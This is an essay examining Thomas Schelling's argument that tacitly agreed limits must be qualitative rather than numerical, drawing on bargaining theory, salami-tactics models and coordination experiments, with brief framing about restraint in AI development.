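# Limits of Kind and Limits of Degree in Tacit Bargaining, and What They Mean for AI

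## Schelling's claim that tacit limits must differ in kind

In tacit bargaining, two sides reach an understanding through their actions and their guesses about each other, without open negotiation or an enforceable agreement. Drivers do this in a traffic jam, as do neighbours who are not on speaking terms, and governments at war do it when each holds back a weapon because it expects the other to do the same. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a tacit limit has to mark a difference in kind. Two enemies can both keep to "no poison gas", but they will struggle to keep to "not much poison gas" because neither knows how much the other would call much. Schelling returned to the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on how states bargain with the power to hurt.

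The claim matters for AI because AI progress mostly comes by degrees, as newer models use more computation and score higher. If rivals can tacitly agree on a limit only where there is a difference in kind, companies or governments that wanted to restrain themselves without a treaty might find no obvious place to stop.

### Focal points

Schelling's everyday example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to look. Both need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it stands out from the alternatives.

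What makes a meeting place stand out depends on the people and the setting. It could be precedent, symmetry, or a private joke that sends two people separated in a store to the lost-and-found counter. People lost on a circular plain may head for the centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Uniqueness matters as well as prominence, because the lost-and-found counter doesn't help if the store has several.

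Unlike the couple, who want the same thing, rivals in a bargaining game prefer different agreements, although both prefer any agreement to none. Schelling's example is two parachutists who have landed apart, must meet to be rescued, and dislike walking. If their maps show a single house, both will go there, and the one who landed near it wins the bargain. The other would like a fairer division of the walking, but he can't make a counter-offer, and the map shows no other obvious place to meet. A focal point can therefore work even when it is quite unfair.

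### Rivals who could not negotiate

Schelling had in mind the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear weapons by the 1950s and had reason to keep any war between them or their allies short of an all-out one. A war can stay limited only if the two sides have at least some shared recognition of the limits. But governments find it hard to talk during a war or on the edge of one, and each may worry that an offer to negotiate will look like eagerness to settle. One side may even prefer that the danger of unlimited war remain. For example, if Soviet leaders refused to discuss how to contain a war, American leaders would think harder before answering a local attack with atomic weapons. And if the two sides did talk, neither would trust the other to keep a promise that no court could enforce.

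Weapons designers had meanwhile produced nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, along with nuclear depth charges and nuclear rockets for air combat. Some people concluded that a small nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. Schelling replied, in an appendix on nuclear weapons and limited war, that this argument was based entirely on what the weapons do to their targets and left out how enemies come to recognise a limit.

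### The claim

Schelling states the claim several times in slightly different words, first about bargaining in general. He writes that people's expectations tend not to settle on an outcome that differs only by degree from its neighbours, because a bargainer needs a reason to stand firm, and a continuum (a range of options in which each differs only slightly from the next) offers none. At a conspicuous point, the bargainer can at least ask, "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can stand firm there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

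Schelling makes the claim more firmly when he applies it to war. Tacit agreements, and agreements that grow out of patchy negotiation, need terms "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and cannot be simply a matter of degree. He describes warfare as "a lumpy, discrete world" in which the two sides recognise differences of quality better than differences of quantity. In the appendix he applies this to atomic weapons. Their sizes, targets and means of delivery had come to vary almost continuously, so a government could draw a line anywhere and therefore had no good argument for drawing it in one place rather than another. He concludes that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous".

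A limit in kind separates two classes of thing, such as nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. A numerical limit marks a point on a scale, such as a ban on explosions above 150 kilotons. Put simply, Schelling's claim is that rivals who cannot negotiate will find and keep limits in kind but not numerical ones. He hedges his conclusion about war, saying that it is "probably" the one to draw from the analysis, if there are important conclusions to draw at all.

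Schelling's main illustration is poison gas, which the main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use on each other in battle. He asks what other understanding about gas the two sides could have reached without discussing it. They might have allowed it only against soldiers, only by the defending side, only after a warning, or only when carried by a projectile. Some of these rules make sense, and some might have been more even-handed in their effect on the war. But unlike "no gas", "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Each side could only guess at the other's answers, and a wrong guess might have spoiled the chance of any limit.

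But almost none of the rejected rules on that list are numbers. Most are limits in kind by the definition above, since soldiers differ in kind from civilians, and defenders from attackers. "No gas" beats them because there is only one way to use none and many ways to use some. The example is good support for the idea that a tacit limit has to stand out from its competitors, but much weaker support for the idea that numbers in particular will fail.

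In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling begins the nuclear version of the argument with a number: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" He then turns to other sorts of limits. If a government may use nuclear weapons only against troops in the field, how close to a village may it drop one? If it may use them only in a desperate situation, how desperate must the situation be? If it may use them only on one bridge, won't there soon be a second target almost as tempting? Schelling contrasts all of these limits with "no nuclears", which needs no further explanation.

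This passage raises two separate worries. The first, about how rivals choose a limit, is that they will never settle on ten, because they have no more reason to choose ten than eleven. The second, about whether a limit lasts, is that a government that has used a nuclear weapon once will find the second use easier. Schelling says that breaking a precedent takes much more argument and nerve than repeating oneself, and by then the enemy expects the repetition.

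### Where a limit gets its authority

Schelling thinks "no nuclear weapons" works as a limit mostly because everybody regards nuclear weapons as different, whether or not they really are. He asks why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from the same explosive power in TNT, dropped in a single attack, and answers that everybody knows it is different. The difference is a convention, with no physical or military reason behind it. Schelling agreed with President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 statement that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and added that it is by convention that nuclear weapons are not conventional.

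Borders work in the same way. The ground was much the same a hundred miles to either side of the frontier between Iran and the Soviet Union, yet an army that crossed that frontier would have changed the war. In the 1960 appendix, Schelling makes the general point that a limit's authority lies "in the expectations themselves" and not in the thing they attach to. The object still matters, because it usually has to supply something unique for expectations to attach to. But a limit in kind does not need a natural gap between the things it separates. The smallest nuclear weapons and the largest loads of conventional explosive overlap in power, and the limit still separates nuclear from conventional weapons.

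If a limit gets its authority from expectations, governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling suggests that a programme of digging with nuclear explosives, especially in poorer countries, would help erode the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Even a long discussion of a ban on nuclear tests, he suggests, would probably reinforce it. He also thinks the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear with their first use.

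Schelling also names some practical conditions. Each side must be able to make its own forces obey the limit, and a pilot can recognise a river more easily than an arbitrary line on his chart. A breach should also be easy to notice. These conditions favour simple limits, but a number that both sides could easily measure might also meet them.

### How far the claim reaches

Schelling ends his 1960 discussion of limited war by suggesting that his claim about tacit limits also holds for restrained competition in every other field. In *Arms and Influence* he gives examples: firms that compete through advertising but do not cut prices, candidates who attack each other's policies but not their private lives, and street gangs that fight with fists and stones but not knives or guns. He sees similar thresholds in racial negotiations and in disciplining children.

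Schelling claimed very little about how often rivals find such limits. He writes that the analysis gives "no new strong sense of probability". He thought there were better grounds for believing in limited war than everything he had argued, namely that the Korean War stayed limited and that the main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. He offered advice on where to look for the terms. His claim is therefore conditional: if rivals reach a tacit limit at all, it will be a limit of kind. A war without any limits is consistent with this, but a numerical limit that two enemies kept for years without ever discussing it would appear to count against it.

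And he let some numbers in. A parallel of latitude may serve as a limit, Schelling says, when no more natural line is available, and the thirty-eighth parallel seemed to him a powerful focus for stalemate in Korea. A parallel is a point on a numerical scale. What it has in its favour, as he explains in the later book, is that such lines are "on everybody's map", and a line a fraction of a degree farther north is on nobody's. Money gives another case. Two people who must divide $100 without talking can split it in thousands of ways, and he treats fifty-fifty as the obvious one, as did nearly everyone he asked. Numbers have a pull in open bargaining too. A car salesman who works out his rock-bottom price at $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to take off the $7.63. After long argument over how countries should pay for UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, the winning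 formula was a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. (It was also the formula the United States preferred, as he notes.)

These cases are hard to reconcile with the statement that terms cannot be a matter of degree, unless "qualitative" means something looser than "non-numerical". Schelling explains that bargainers stop at outcomes set apart from the continuum by prominence, uniqueness, simplicity, precedent, or some rationale. A half share has most of these features and a 49 per cent share has none, so in this sense a half differs in quality from the numbers on either side of it. But Schelling also contrasts the qualitative and discrete with the quantitative and continuous, as though the problem were the scale itself, and he never quite chooses between these two senses of "qualitative".

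The claim is also much weaker where people can negotiate. Schelling says that two governments with enough time and lawyers could run a line across Korea "almost anywhere", regardless of landmarks. Tacit bargainers have to make proposals through the pattern of their actions, which can convey little detail. So he expects the truce lines that diplomats negotiate to be more complicated than the ones that armies reach by themselves. But he doesn't sharply separate the two kinds of bargaining, since focal points also influence people who can talk, only less strongly.

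One of Schelling's cases suggests that even a complicated rule can serve as a focal point in tacit bargaining if somebody drafted it beforehand and it has no rival. Enemies in the Second World War largely kept to the detailed Geneva rules on prisoners and hospitals, although they didn't trust each other and had no time to negotiate. Schelling's explanation is that a single worked-out text already existed, which they could either accept or do without. If there had been several competing texts, they might not have settled on any of them.

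### Two readings

All these cases illustrate the argument but cannot prove it. In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says that he has used historical examples "usually as illustration, not evidence". He describes the people who answered his puzzles for the 1960 book as an unscientific sample. He also proposed a test in which the members of a group separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that those who chose simple, all-or-none limits would find others who had written the same one, and that the rest would find few or none. But he said the exercise would not prove which limits are capable of stability and authority.

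Readers often confuse two versions of Schelling's claim. On the strong reading, a limit at any point on a scale will fail unless the parties negotiate it. The language of the appendix favours this reading. On the weak reading, a tacit limit must stand out, and most numbers do not. The examples of parallels of latitude and the even split favour the weak reading, and so does the gas example when examined closely.

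A single clear case of rivals finding and keeping a numerical limit without negotiating would refute the strong reading. The weak reading is harder to refute, because a defender can always say afterwards that a number that held must have been prominent and one that failed was not. A fair test requires establishing which limits stand out before seeing which ones last, and Schelling's prize puzzle is one way to do that. If the strong reading is right, rivals who want to cap anything that varies by degree need a negotiated agreement. If only the weak reading is right, they may not need one, provided they can find a number that both already have in mind or make one conspicuous enough.

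## Why a continuum should invite haggling, and where the argument may fail

Schelling gives at least four reasons why a limit on a continuum should fail, and he moves between them freely. Each implies a different requirement for a limit, and numerical limits meet some of these requirements better than others.

### Four mechanisms

The parachutist puzzle is a coordination problem, in which two sides have to choose the same line without conferring. If one side expects 30 and the other expects 40, the second will go to 40 in good faith and its rival will see a breach. A continuum makes coordination harder only because it offers more ways to miss. Two people who pick at random from 101 points will match about once in a hundred tries, whereas with two options they will match half the time. The rivals need one option that stands out to both, and very little is needed to create one. Schelling imagines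 a parachutist who remarks, just before the plane fails, that in an emergency he would make for the highest hill. His companion may think this a stupid plan but will go to the hill, because nobody has proposed anything else. A number that one side had announced could work in the same way.

Where a bargainer can stop depends on what a concession signals. He can hold at 50 per cent but not at 49, because he needs a reason for his position that would not serve equally well one step further back. Troops who have fallen back to a river have such a reason, since everybody can see why they might make a stand there. This mechanism only makes sense where positions come in an order, and Schelling's own illustration of it is a percentage, so it is hard to read as an argument against numbers.

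To recognize a breach, each side must notice quickly when the other crosses the line, and both must agree that it was crossed. This depends on information and has little to do with whether the line separates two kinds of thing. A radar operator can check an arbitrary cap of 37 aircraft but not a rule against flying with hostile intent, even though that rule marks a difference in kind. Schelling, however, writes that the need for discrete limits is "not just a matter of making violations easy to recognize".

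The worry about precedent is that one exception licenses the next. Schelling thought that a breach also endangers other rules, because it is evidence that the enemy may not respect those either. He compared the first nuclear shot in a limited war to a boy pulling a switchblade on his teacher. Whatever they were arguing about before, the teacher now has to deal with the knife. How far an exception spreads probably depends on the reason people give for it. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe argument as layered, with theories influencing the choice of rules and rules influencing decisions. If a government fires one small nuclear shell on the theory that it is just another kind of artillery, the same theory would justify firing a second.

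The political scientist James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) offers a way to sort these four. It treats cooperation between states as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. States must first settle on one of many possible deals, then keep to it when each could gain by cheating. Coordination and the stopping place belong to bargaining, while recognition and precedent belong mostly to enforcement. A limit can do well at one and badly at the other. Two air forces would be very unlikely to arrive at a cap of 37 aircraft by themselves, but if they did accept one, they could police it easily. They might both think of a ban on "aggressive" patrols at once, but that ban might collapse within a week.

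### What bargaining theory leaves open

Game theory gives some support to the coordination argument. The standard model is the Nash demand game, in which two people each write down a claim on $100 without seeing the other's. If the claims total $100 or less, each person gets what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose one player claims $37. The other's best reply is $63, since a smaller claim would get him less and a larger one would get him nothing. The best reply to $63 is likewise $37. Neither player can gain by changing only his own claim, so game theorists call this pair of claims an equilibrium. The same is true of 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and any other pair that adds up to $100. There are 101 such pairs in whole dollars, and assuming that both players are rational doesn't single one out. Players in experiments do cluster on a few splits, so something outside the mathematics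 must be guiding them.

Nash and other theorists got a single answer by adding assumptions, among them that the two bargainers are symmetrical. Schelling objected, in another appendix to the 1960 book, that rational people need not expect a symmetrical result. He also showed why talking does not remove the problem. Suppose two people may negotiate freely until midnight, when a referee compares their latest offers. Changing an offer takes some time, however little, so there is a last moment when either can start to change theirs. If they have not agreed by then, each must choose a final offer without knowing the other's, as in the demand game.

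But the same trouble can arise without a continuum. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players win only if both choose heads or both choose tails, and one prefers heads while the other prefers tails. The two options differ in kind, and matching on either is an equilibrium. Having fewer options makes a lucky match more likely, but the players still need some reason to choose one over the other. The theory therefore supports the claim that rivals need something to single out a limit, but it doesn't settle whether a number can do that.

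### Salami tactics in numbers

Even when rivals have a limit, one of them may try to wear it away with salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to be worth resisting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credits the idea to children. A child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water, and then he wades about without going deeper. Before long he is swimming, and his parents are shouting at him not to go out of sight.

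A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose a rival's advance runs from 0 (complete restraint) to 1 (a full advance). The victim loses 100 from a full advance and proportionally less from a smaller one. Retaliating reverses the latest step, but the victim loses 5 by doing it. A step of 0.05 also takes 5 from the victim, so it gains nothing by resisting that step and would be worse off resisting a smaller one. Twenty steps of 0.05 cover the whole range, so the victim ends up losing 100 even though it would not have gained by resisting any single step.

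Now suppose the range has a recognised line, and that when the rival crosses it, the victim puts the chance of a full advance at 60 per cent. The expected loss is then 60, however short the step over the line. Retaliating is worth 5 even if it has only a one in ten chance of stopping the advance, because it still saves an expected 6.

The line in this calculation doesn't have to separate two kinds of thing. Suppose it is at 0.30. A rival who moves from 0.30 to 0.31 does damage worth 1, which the victim would normally overlook. But if both sides treat 0.30 as the limit, the same move raises the victim's estimate to 60 per cent and brings retaliation. A ban on a class of weapon would work through the same jump in expectations.

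The 60 per cent is an assumption, but an example shows how such a jump could happen. Suppose there are 900 possible rivals, of whom 36 mean to take everything and 864 want only a little more, if they can have it without resistance. At an unmarked point all 900 take the small step, so the victim learns nothing from it. The chance of a full advance is still 36 in 900, or 4 per cent, and the expected loss, counting the step itself, is just under 5, so the victim lets it go. At a line that everybody expects the victim to defend, most of the 864 hold back. If 24 of them cross along with the 36, then 36 of the 60 who crossed, or 60 per cent, mean to take everything. Crossing the line is informative because people expect the victim to defend it, and this information gives the victim a reason to do so.

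Governments can create such a line where no natural one exists. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe American troops in Cold War Europe as "plate glass". The troops were too few to win a land war against the Red Army, but the Soviet Union could only have attacked in strength, and an attack that large would have made its intentions unmistakable.

*The Art of Commitment* also contains a remedy that needs no line. A country may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting, unpredictably, to things it could have ignored. If the victim in the example retaliated against one step in ten at random, a rival taking twenty steps would have an 88 per cent chance of provoking it at least once. Each retaliation would do the victim at least as much harm as it prevented, so the victim would have to be willing to look unreasonable.

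A weakness of the example is that the victim compares 5 with the loss from a single step and never asks where the steps are heading. If it did, it would foresee a loss of 100 and resist the first slice. One might conclude that salami tactics only work on the short-sighted.

### Fearon's model of creeping demands

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows that this conclusion would be wrong. In its model, two states divide a territory in each period. State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Holding more land in one period improves a state's odds in a war in the next, so every concession weakens State 2's position in later bargaining. Both states know all this and take every future period into account.

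Write x for State 1's present share and y for the share it demands next. Let p(x) be State 1's chance of winning a war when it holds x, and let c be the cost of war to State 2. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period relative to this one. If State 2 values land in simple proportion to its amount, State 1 will demand the y that leaves State 2 indifferent between fighting and accepting:

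(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what State 2 gets by fighting now. The right side is one period of peace with a smaller territory, followed by the value of fighting next time at worse odds. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, so p(x) = x and the equation reduces to y = x + c(1 − δ)². Suppose that war costs State 2 as much as one period's income from the whole territory (c = 1) and that δ is 0.9. State 1 then takes another 1 per cent of the whole territory each period. Starting from an even split, State 2 loses everything in fifty periods, because it foresees each loss but never finds one worth a war. Fearon writes that a state can't credibly threaten to fight over "a small enough piece of salami".

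This supports Schelling's suspicion of the continuum, but two variations on the model are evidence against it. If the land has no effect on military strength, State 1 makes a single demand, worth c(1 − δ), and then stops. With the same numbers, its share rises from 50 per cent to 60 and stays there. State 1's gains can also level off when land does affect strength, if the effect is weak enough. If each extra 1 per cent of the territory adds only half a percentage point to State 1's chance of winning, the slices get smaller and its share approaches 70 per cent.

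There is nothing special about 60 or 70 per cent in these examples. If war reduced State 2's payoff by only 0.7 instead of 1, the limit in the case where land has no effect on strength would be 57 per cent, and it would hold equally well. State 1 stops because State 2 would fight over any further loss. A bargainer at that point can answer "why not a little more?" without appealing to prominence, precedent or a difference in kind.

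The model assumes that each state knows how much the other would lose by going to war, whereas real governments have to guess. A rival that is unsure at what point its victim would fight has good reason to look for some other sign of where to stop, and a focal point could provide one. The result also depends on one side making all the offers. Fearon considers a version in which both states make simultaneous demands, as in the Nash demand game. In that version, if neither state would ever prefer war to the existing division, almost any sequence of divisions that changes slowly enough can be an equilibrium, so the problem of choosing among them returns.

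A limit in kind can make matters worse. Suppose the two states face each other across a river, and whoever gets a foothold on the far bank is certain to win any later war. State 1 holds half the land, but its army is stronger and has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war fought now. δ is still 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. For State 1, war is worth 7 in total and the present division only 5, so it wants more land. Fighting is worth 1 to State 2, while giving up any land across the river is worth at most 0.5, because it would lose the rest in the next period. So they fight, even though both would prefer a permanent division of 75 to 25, which is worth 7.5 to State 1 and 2.5 to State 2. State 1 can't bind itself to stop there after it has crossed.

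Without the river, small concessions could have kept the peace, though State 2 might have slowly disappeared as a result. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example of strategic ground where a small transfer might bring a large military advantage. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in surprise attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first. In all these cases, a state fights now because its rival can't commit to restraint later.

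A sharp break therefore has opposite effects depending on whether both sides can accept the status quo. If they can, indivisible stakes tend to preserve it, since neither side will give up even the smallest available piece. If one side would rather fight than accept the status quo, the break rules out the small concessions that might have satisfied it. Schelling's armies stop at the river because both want to stop somewhere, and he says little about what happens when one is determined to cross.

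### Slippery slopes

Slippery-slope reasoning separately supports the argument from precedent, and it applies even without a rival. Opponents of small nuclear weapons sometimes compared a single nuclear shot to one little drink for a recovering alcoholic. The drinker has nobody to coordinate with, but one drink may make him worse at refusing the next, and "none" is easier to keep to than "not many". This is a reason to think that absolute limits last longer, but it isn't evidence about how two enemies would find a limit in the first place.

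Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes the process with a thought experiment. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his pacifism is still harmless, so he accepts. Suppose he would be content to go down to 95 per cent and no further. By the sixth pill, the Gandhi who decides has only 95 per cent of the original pacifism, and he would be content with 90. Alexander's solution is to set up a fence in advance. Before he starts, Gandhi gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes more than five pills.

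Gandhi's fence at five pills holds because he has tied a penalty to it, not because five is a prominent number. Alexander's other example does rely on prominence. A man playing a computer game on a work night plans to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and they will seem just as harmless at 12:10. He can stop only if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing until dawn. Midnight works well as a fence because it is a round number, and Alexander thinks 12:10 would be much harder to defend. Neither fence separates two kinds of thing, since the sixth pill is the same as the fifth and the game is the same after midnight.

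In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh went further in separating slippery slopes from continua. He counts as a slippery slope any case in which one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose, even if the two decisions don't lie on the same scale. His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state can withdraw. It might give gun control campaigners a victory that makes legislators more willing to follow them. If registering is a nuisance, fewer people will own guns and vote to protect them. And a list of gun owners' addresses would make confiscation easier.

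Only one of the mechanisms in Volokh's example depends on small steps, namely that busy people may ignore a series of changes that each look trivial. The others could take a country from registering guns to confiscating them, even though the two differ in kind and even if everybody saw the line clearly. A limit in kind therefore gives some protection against inattention, but much less against changes in attitudes, power or costs.

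One exception does not always lead to another. Volokh points out that societies accept police forces, even though some police forces have grown into police states. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and Alexander suggests that tradition has turned this exception to free speech into a new fence. Anyone who forecasts that one exception will lead to more therefore needs to identify a mechanism for that particular case.

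### Zero, one half and round numbers

The most direct objection to Schelling's claim is that some quantities stand out. Zero is the clearest case. It is the same in every unit of measurement and lies at the end of the scale, so nobody can propose a little less. It also separates having none of something from having some, which makes it both a quantity and a difference in kind. This makes the claim hard to test, because Schelling's best examples, "no gas" and "no nuclear weapons", are both limits of zero. If such limits hold, the reason could be that they are qualitative or that zero is the most prominent number.

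One half doesn't depend on units either, but the parties must agree on what they are halving and see themselves as equals. Schelling asked people to imagine two taxpayers who have to divide a $25 tax bill without talking. When he gave their incomes as $100 and $150, most respondents abandoned the even split and divided the bill 10 to 15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split. The sum to divide was the same each time, so the other information respondents had determined which number stood out.

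Round numbers are weaker still, because they depend on the units (100 miles is 161 kilometres) and because other numbers are just as round. With a limit on nuclear weapons, roundness is a reason to prefer ten to eleven, but not to twenty or a hundred. A round number may therefore be good enough to stop a retreat, where the danger is the next small step, and still be a poor way for two rivals who aren't communicating to find the same limit. Already having a reason to look in the right part of the scale would help them.

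A defender of Schelling can still use the looser sense of "qualitative", which covers all of these numbers. But the defender must then give up the idea that there is anything wrong with scales as such.

### Classes with disputed edges

Limits in kind are also open to the question "why not a little more?". The child at the water's edge was under a limit in kind, to stay out of the water, and he got around it by exploiting doubts about what counts as being in. Slantchev gives an example involving states. The Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, and then cuts the road to West Berlin. At each stage the Americans have to decide whether this is an invasion, and each time there is an argument that it isn't.

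Even a border, which seems as clear a limit in kind as there is, contains an unstated numerical limit that a rival can probe for. *The Art of Commitment* concedes that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across a border, but somewhere between a few soldiers and an army, the crossing becomes an invasion.

One could reasonably reply that these classes are badly drawn and that Schelling meant the clear ones. But if a class needs clear edges to serve as a limit, then clarity is at least part of what makes it effective, and some numbers are very clear. Still, a number is only as clear as the measurement behind it. Arms treaties that set numbers usually need negotiated rules about what to count and how, and tacit bargainers have no good way to agree on such rules. This may be a better argument against tacit numerical limits than the one about the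 next small step. It is strongest for quantities that are hard to observe and barely applies to ones both sides can see.

### What would count against the claim

The most serious objection is that the claim may be circular, because we may call a limit "qualitative" only after it has held. For example, if the armies in Korea had ended up far from the thirty-eighth parallel, we could easily have explained that a line of latitude is just one number among many.

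A researcher could measure prominence independently by describing possible limits to people who don't know the outcome and asking which one they would expect a rival to choose. The researcher would separately record whether each limit was a number or a class. Prominence would vary among numbers, with a half more prominent than 37 per cent, and among classes, with "no gas" more prominent than "gas only in self-defence".

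The strong reading of Schelling's claim is that no number will hold without negotiation, so prominent numbers should fail along with obscure ones. The weak reading is that a limit must stand out, so prominent numbers should hold about as well as prominent classes, and obscure classes should do badly. Both readings predict that a limit like "no nuclear weapons" will do well. To tell them apart, we need to look at prominent numbers other than zero and at classes that hardly anyone would have picked.

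The researcher would also have to record failures, including limits that one side proposed and the other ignored. The researcher would have to measure the four mechanisms separately, since rivals may fail to find a number they could have kept, or may find one but fail to keep it because neither could tell when the other had broken it.

If two enemies kept to an obscure number for years without ever discussing it, that would seem to refute both readings. The researcher would first have to check whether the limit was simply the point at which one side would have started to fight, as in Fearon's model. If it was, neither side needed a focal point, and the episode would show that some tacit limits lie outside Schelling's theory.

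## Laboratory experiments on tacit bargaining

In a laboratory, researchers can identify which options stand out before they see which ones people settle on, as a fair test of Schelling's claim requires. They can also put the same bargain to hundreds of people and change one feature at a time. Most experiments examine how two people find the same option without talking, and only a few test whether people keep to it afterwards.

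### The first questionnaires

In one of the puzzles Schelling gave people in the 1950s, two commanders each want as much of the territory on a map as they can get without fighting. Each must send troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. The armies fight if their lines overlap, and they also fight over the empty ground if the lines leave much of it between them.

A river crosses the map, and 14 players on each side drew their line along it. One side had 22 players and the other probably had 21. (The footnote appears to give 23, but its count of 15 players who avoided the river, with 8 × 7 possible pairs among them, only works with 21.) The 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of their 56 possible pairs would have matched. If everyone on one side had been paired with everyone on the other, about 43 per cent of the pairs would have matched, nearly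 all of them on the river. The roads on the map might have allowed a less arbitrary border, but there were several roads and only one river.

The river fits both readings of the claim, since it is prominent and also a different kind of thing from the ground around it. The money puzzles fit the strong reading less well, because it implies that no number should work without negotiation. In the puzzle where two people must write compatible claims on $100, 36 of 40 respondents wrote $50, out of about ten thousand possible claims in whole cents. Two of the others wrote $49 and $49.99, perhaps to be safe.

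People also settled on a number that was a much less obvious choice than an even split. In another puzzle, one player loses $16 and another finds it. They can't agree on a reward, and both will lose the money unless they write down compatible claims. A mediator then suggests to both that the owner take about two thirds, rounded to $11, and the finder $5. All 15 people who answered, eight as owners and seven as finders, accepted the $5, although only the mediator's suggestion distinguished it from other amounts.

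The results were less impressive when the prizes differed. Two players had to choose heads or tails, with heads paying $3 to the first and $2 to the second, and tails the reverse. Of the 22 first players, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 second players. Random pairs of these players would have matched 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for people tossing coins, though Schelling writes that they did much better than chance.

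He never reported results for his prize puzzle about limits on the use of nuclear weapons, in which players may write anything from "no limits" to "no nuclear weapons". If most people chose one extreme or the other, that would confirm that all-or-none limits stand out. But it would reveal little about numbers, because anyone who wanted the prize would avoid the middle of the scale. A researcher could learn more by removing both extremes and asking people to match on the best remaining limit.

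In 1961 Schelling described a further experiment, in which pairs of people would tacitly decide which parts of the United States each would occupy. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017), in *Real-time tacit bargaining, payoff focality, and coordination complexity*, report that he told them there had been some preliminary trials but that he had published no data.

### Payoffs and labels

The people who chose $50 may have had reasons unrelated to matching. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of focal point. Payoff-based focal points, such as an equal split, stand out because of what the players receive, while label-based ones stand out because of something that doesn't affect what they receive, such as an option's name or its position on a map. People may like equal splits for their own sake, or feel guilty about asking for more than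 half, but hardly anyone prefers the letter X to the letter Y. So if behaviour changes when only the labels change, the players are probably using the labels to coordinate.

There is plenty of evidence that people favour equal splits for their own sake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer almost nothing. In most experiments, however, offers average 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. The popularity of $50 therefore shows that people can converge on a number, but it is weaker evidence that they converge because the number is prominent.

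There can also be more than one way to divide something equally. Around 1980 the economist Alvin Roth and his co-workers had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of a prize, and the two players had different prizes. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the tickets 50 to 50. When both knew both prizes, they often moved towards equal expected winnings. If one prize were four times the other, the player with the larger prize would then get 20 tickets and the other player 80. Many pairs ended up between an equal split of the tickets and equal expected winnings.

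These players could exchange offers, so they had a way to compromise. When players cannot communicate, a second focal point can do more to prevent agreement. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1992) dealt two players four cards each from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to write compatible claims to get the money. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a split in proportion to aces would have given them £7.50 and £2.50, while the customary equal split was still £5 each. About half of the players in each position asked for £5. Among those with one ace, 33 per cent asked for £2.50. Among those with three, only 12 per cent asked for £7.50, and 24 per cent asked for £6, a round number in between. A claim of £6 may have seemed moderate, but it was incompatible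 with an opponent's claim of £5.

So a numerical limit can fail because a second number also stands out, even if nobody is tempted to take a little more. A limit in kind could fail for the same reason, for example if one side thought of "no nuclear weapons" and the other thought of "no attacks on cities".

### When the two sides want different things

Label-based focal points work well when both players want the same thing. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested them when players prefer different options. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if they chose the same one. When matching on either option paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two random players would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added ten cents to the first player's payoff under one option and to the second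 player's under the other. The share choosing X fell to 52 per cent, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent.

The players would have matched 50 per cent of the time by tossing coins. They did worse because the two sides leaned in opposite directions. With ten cents at stake, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, as if each were giving way to the other. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and they matched 46 or 47 per cent of the time. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen (2015) later repeated this kind of game with all the payoffs tripled. Higher stakes led more people to follow the label when the players' interests agreed, but not when they conflicted.

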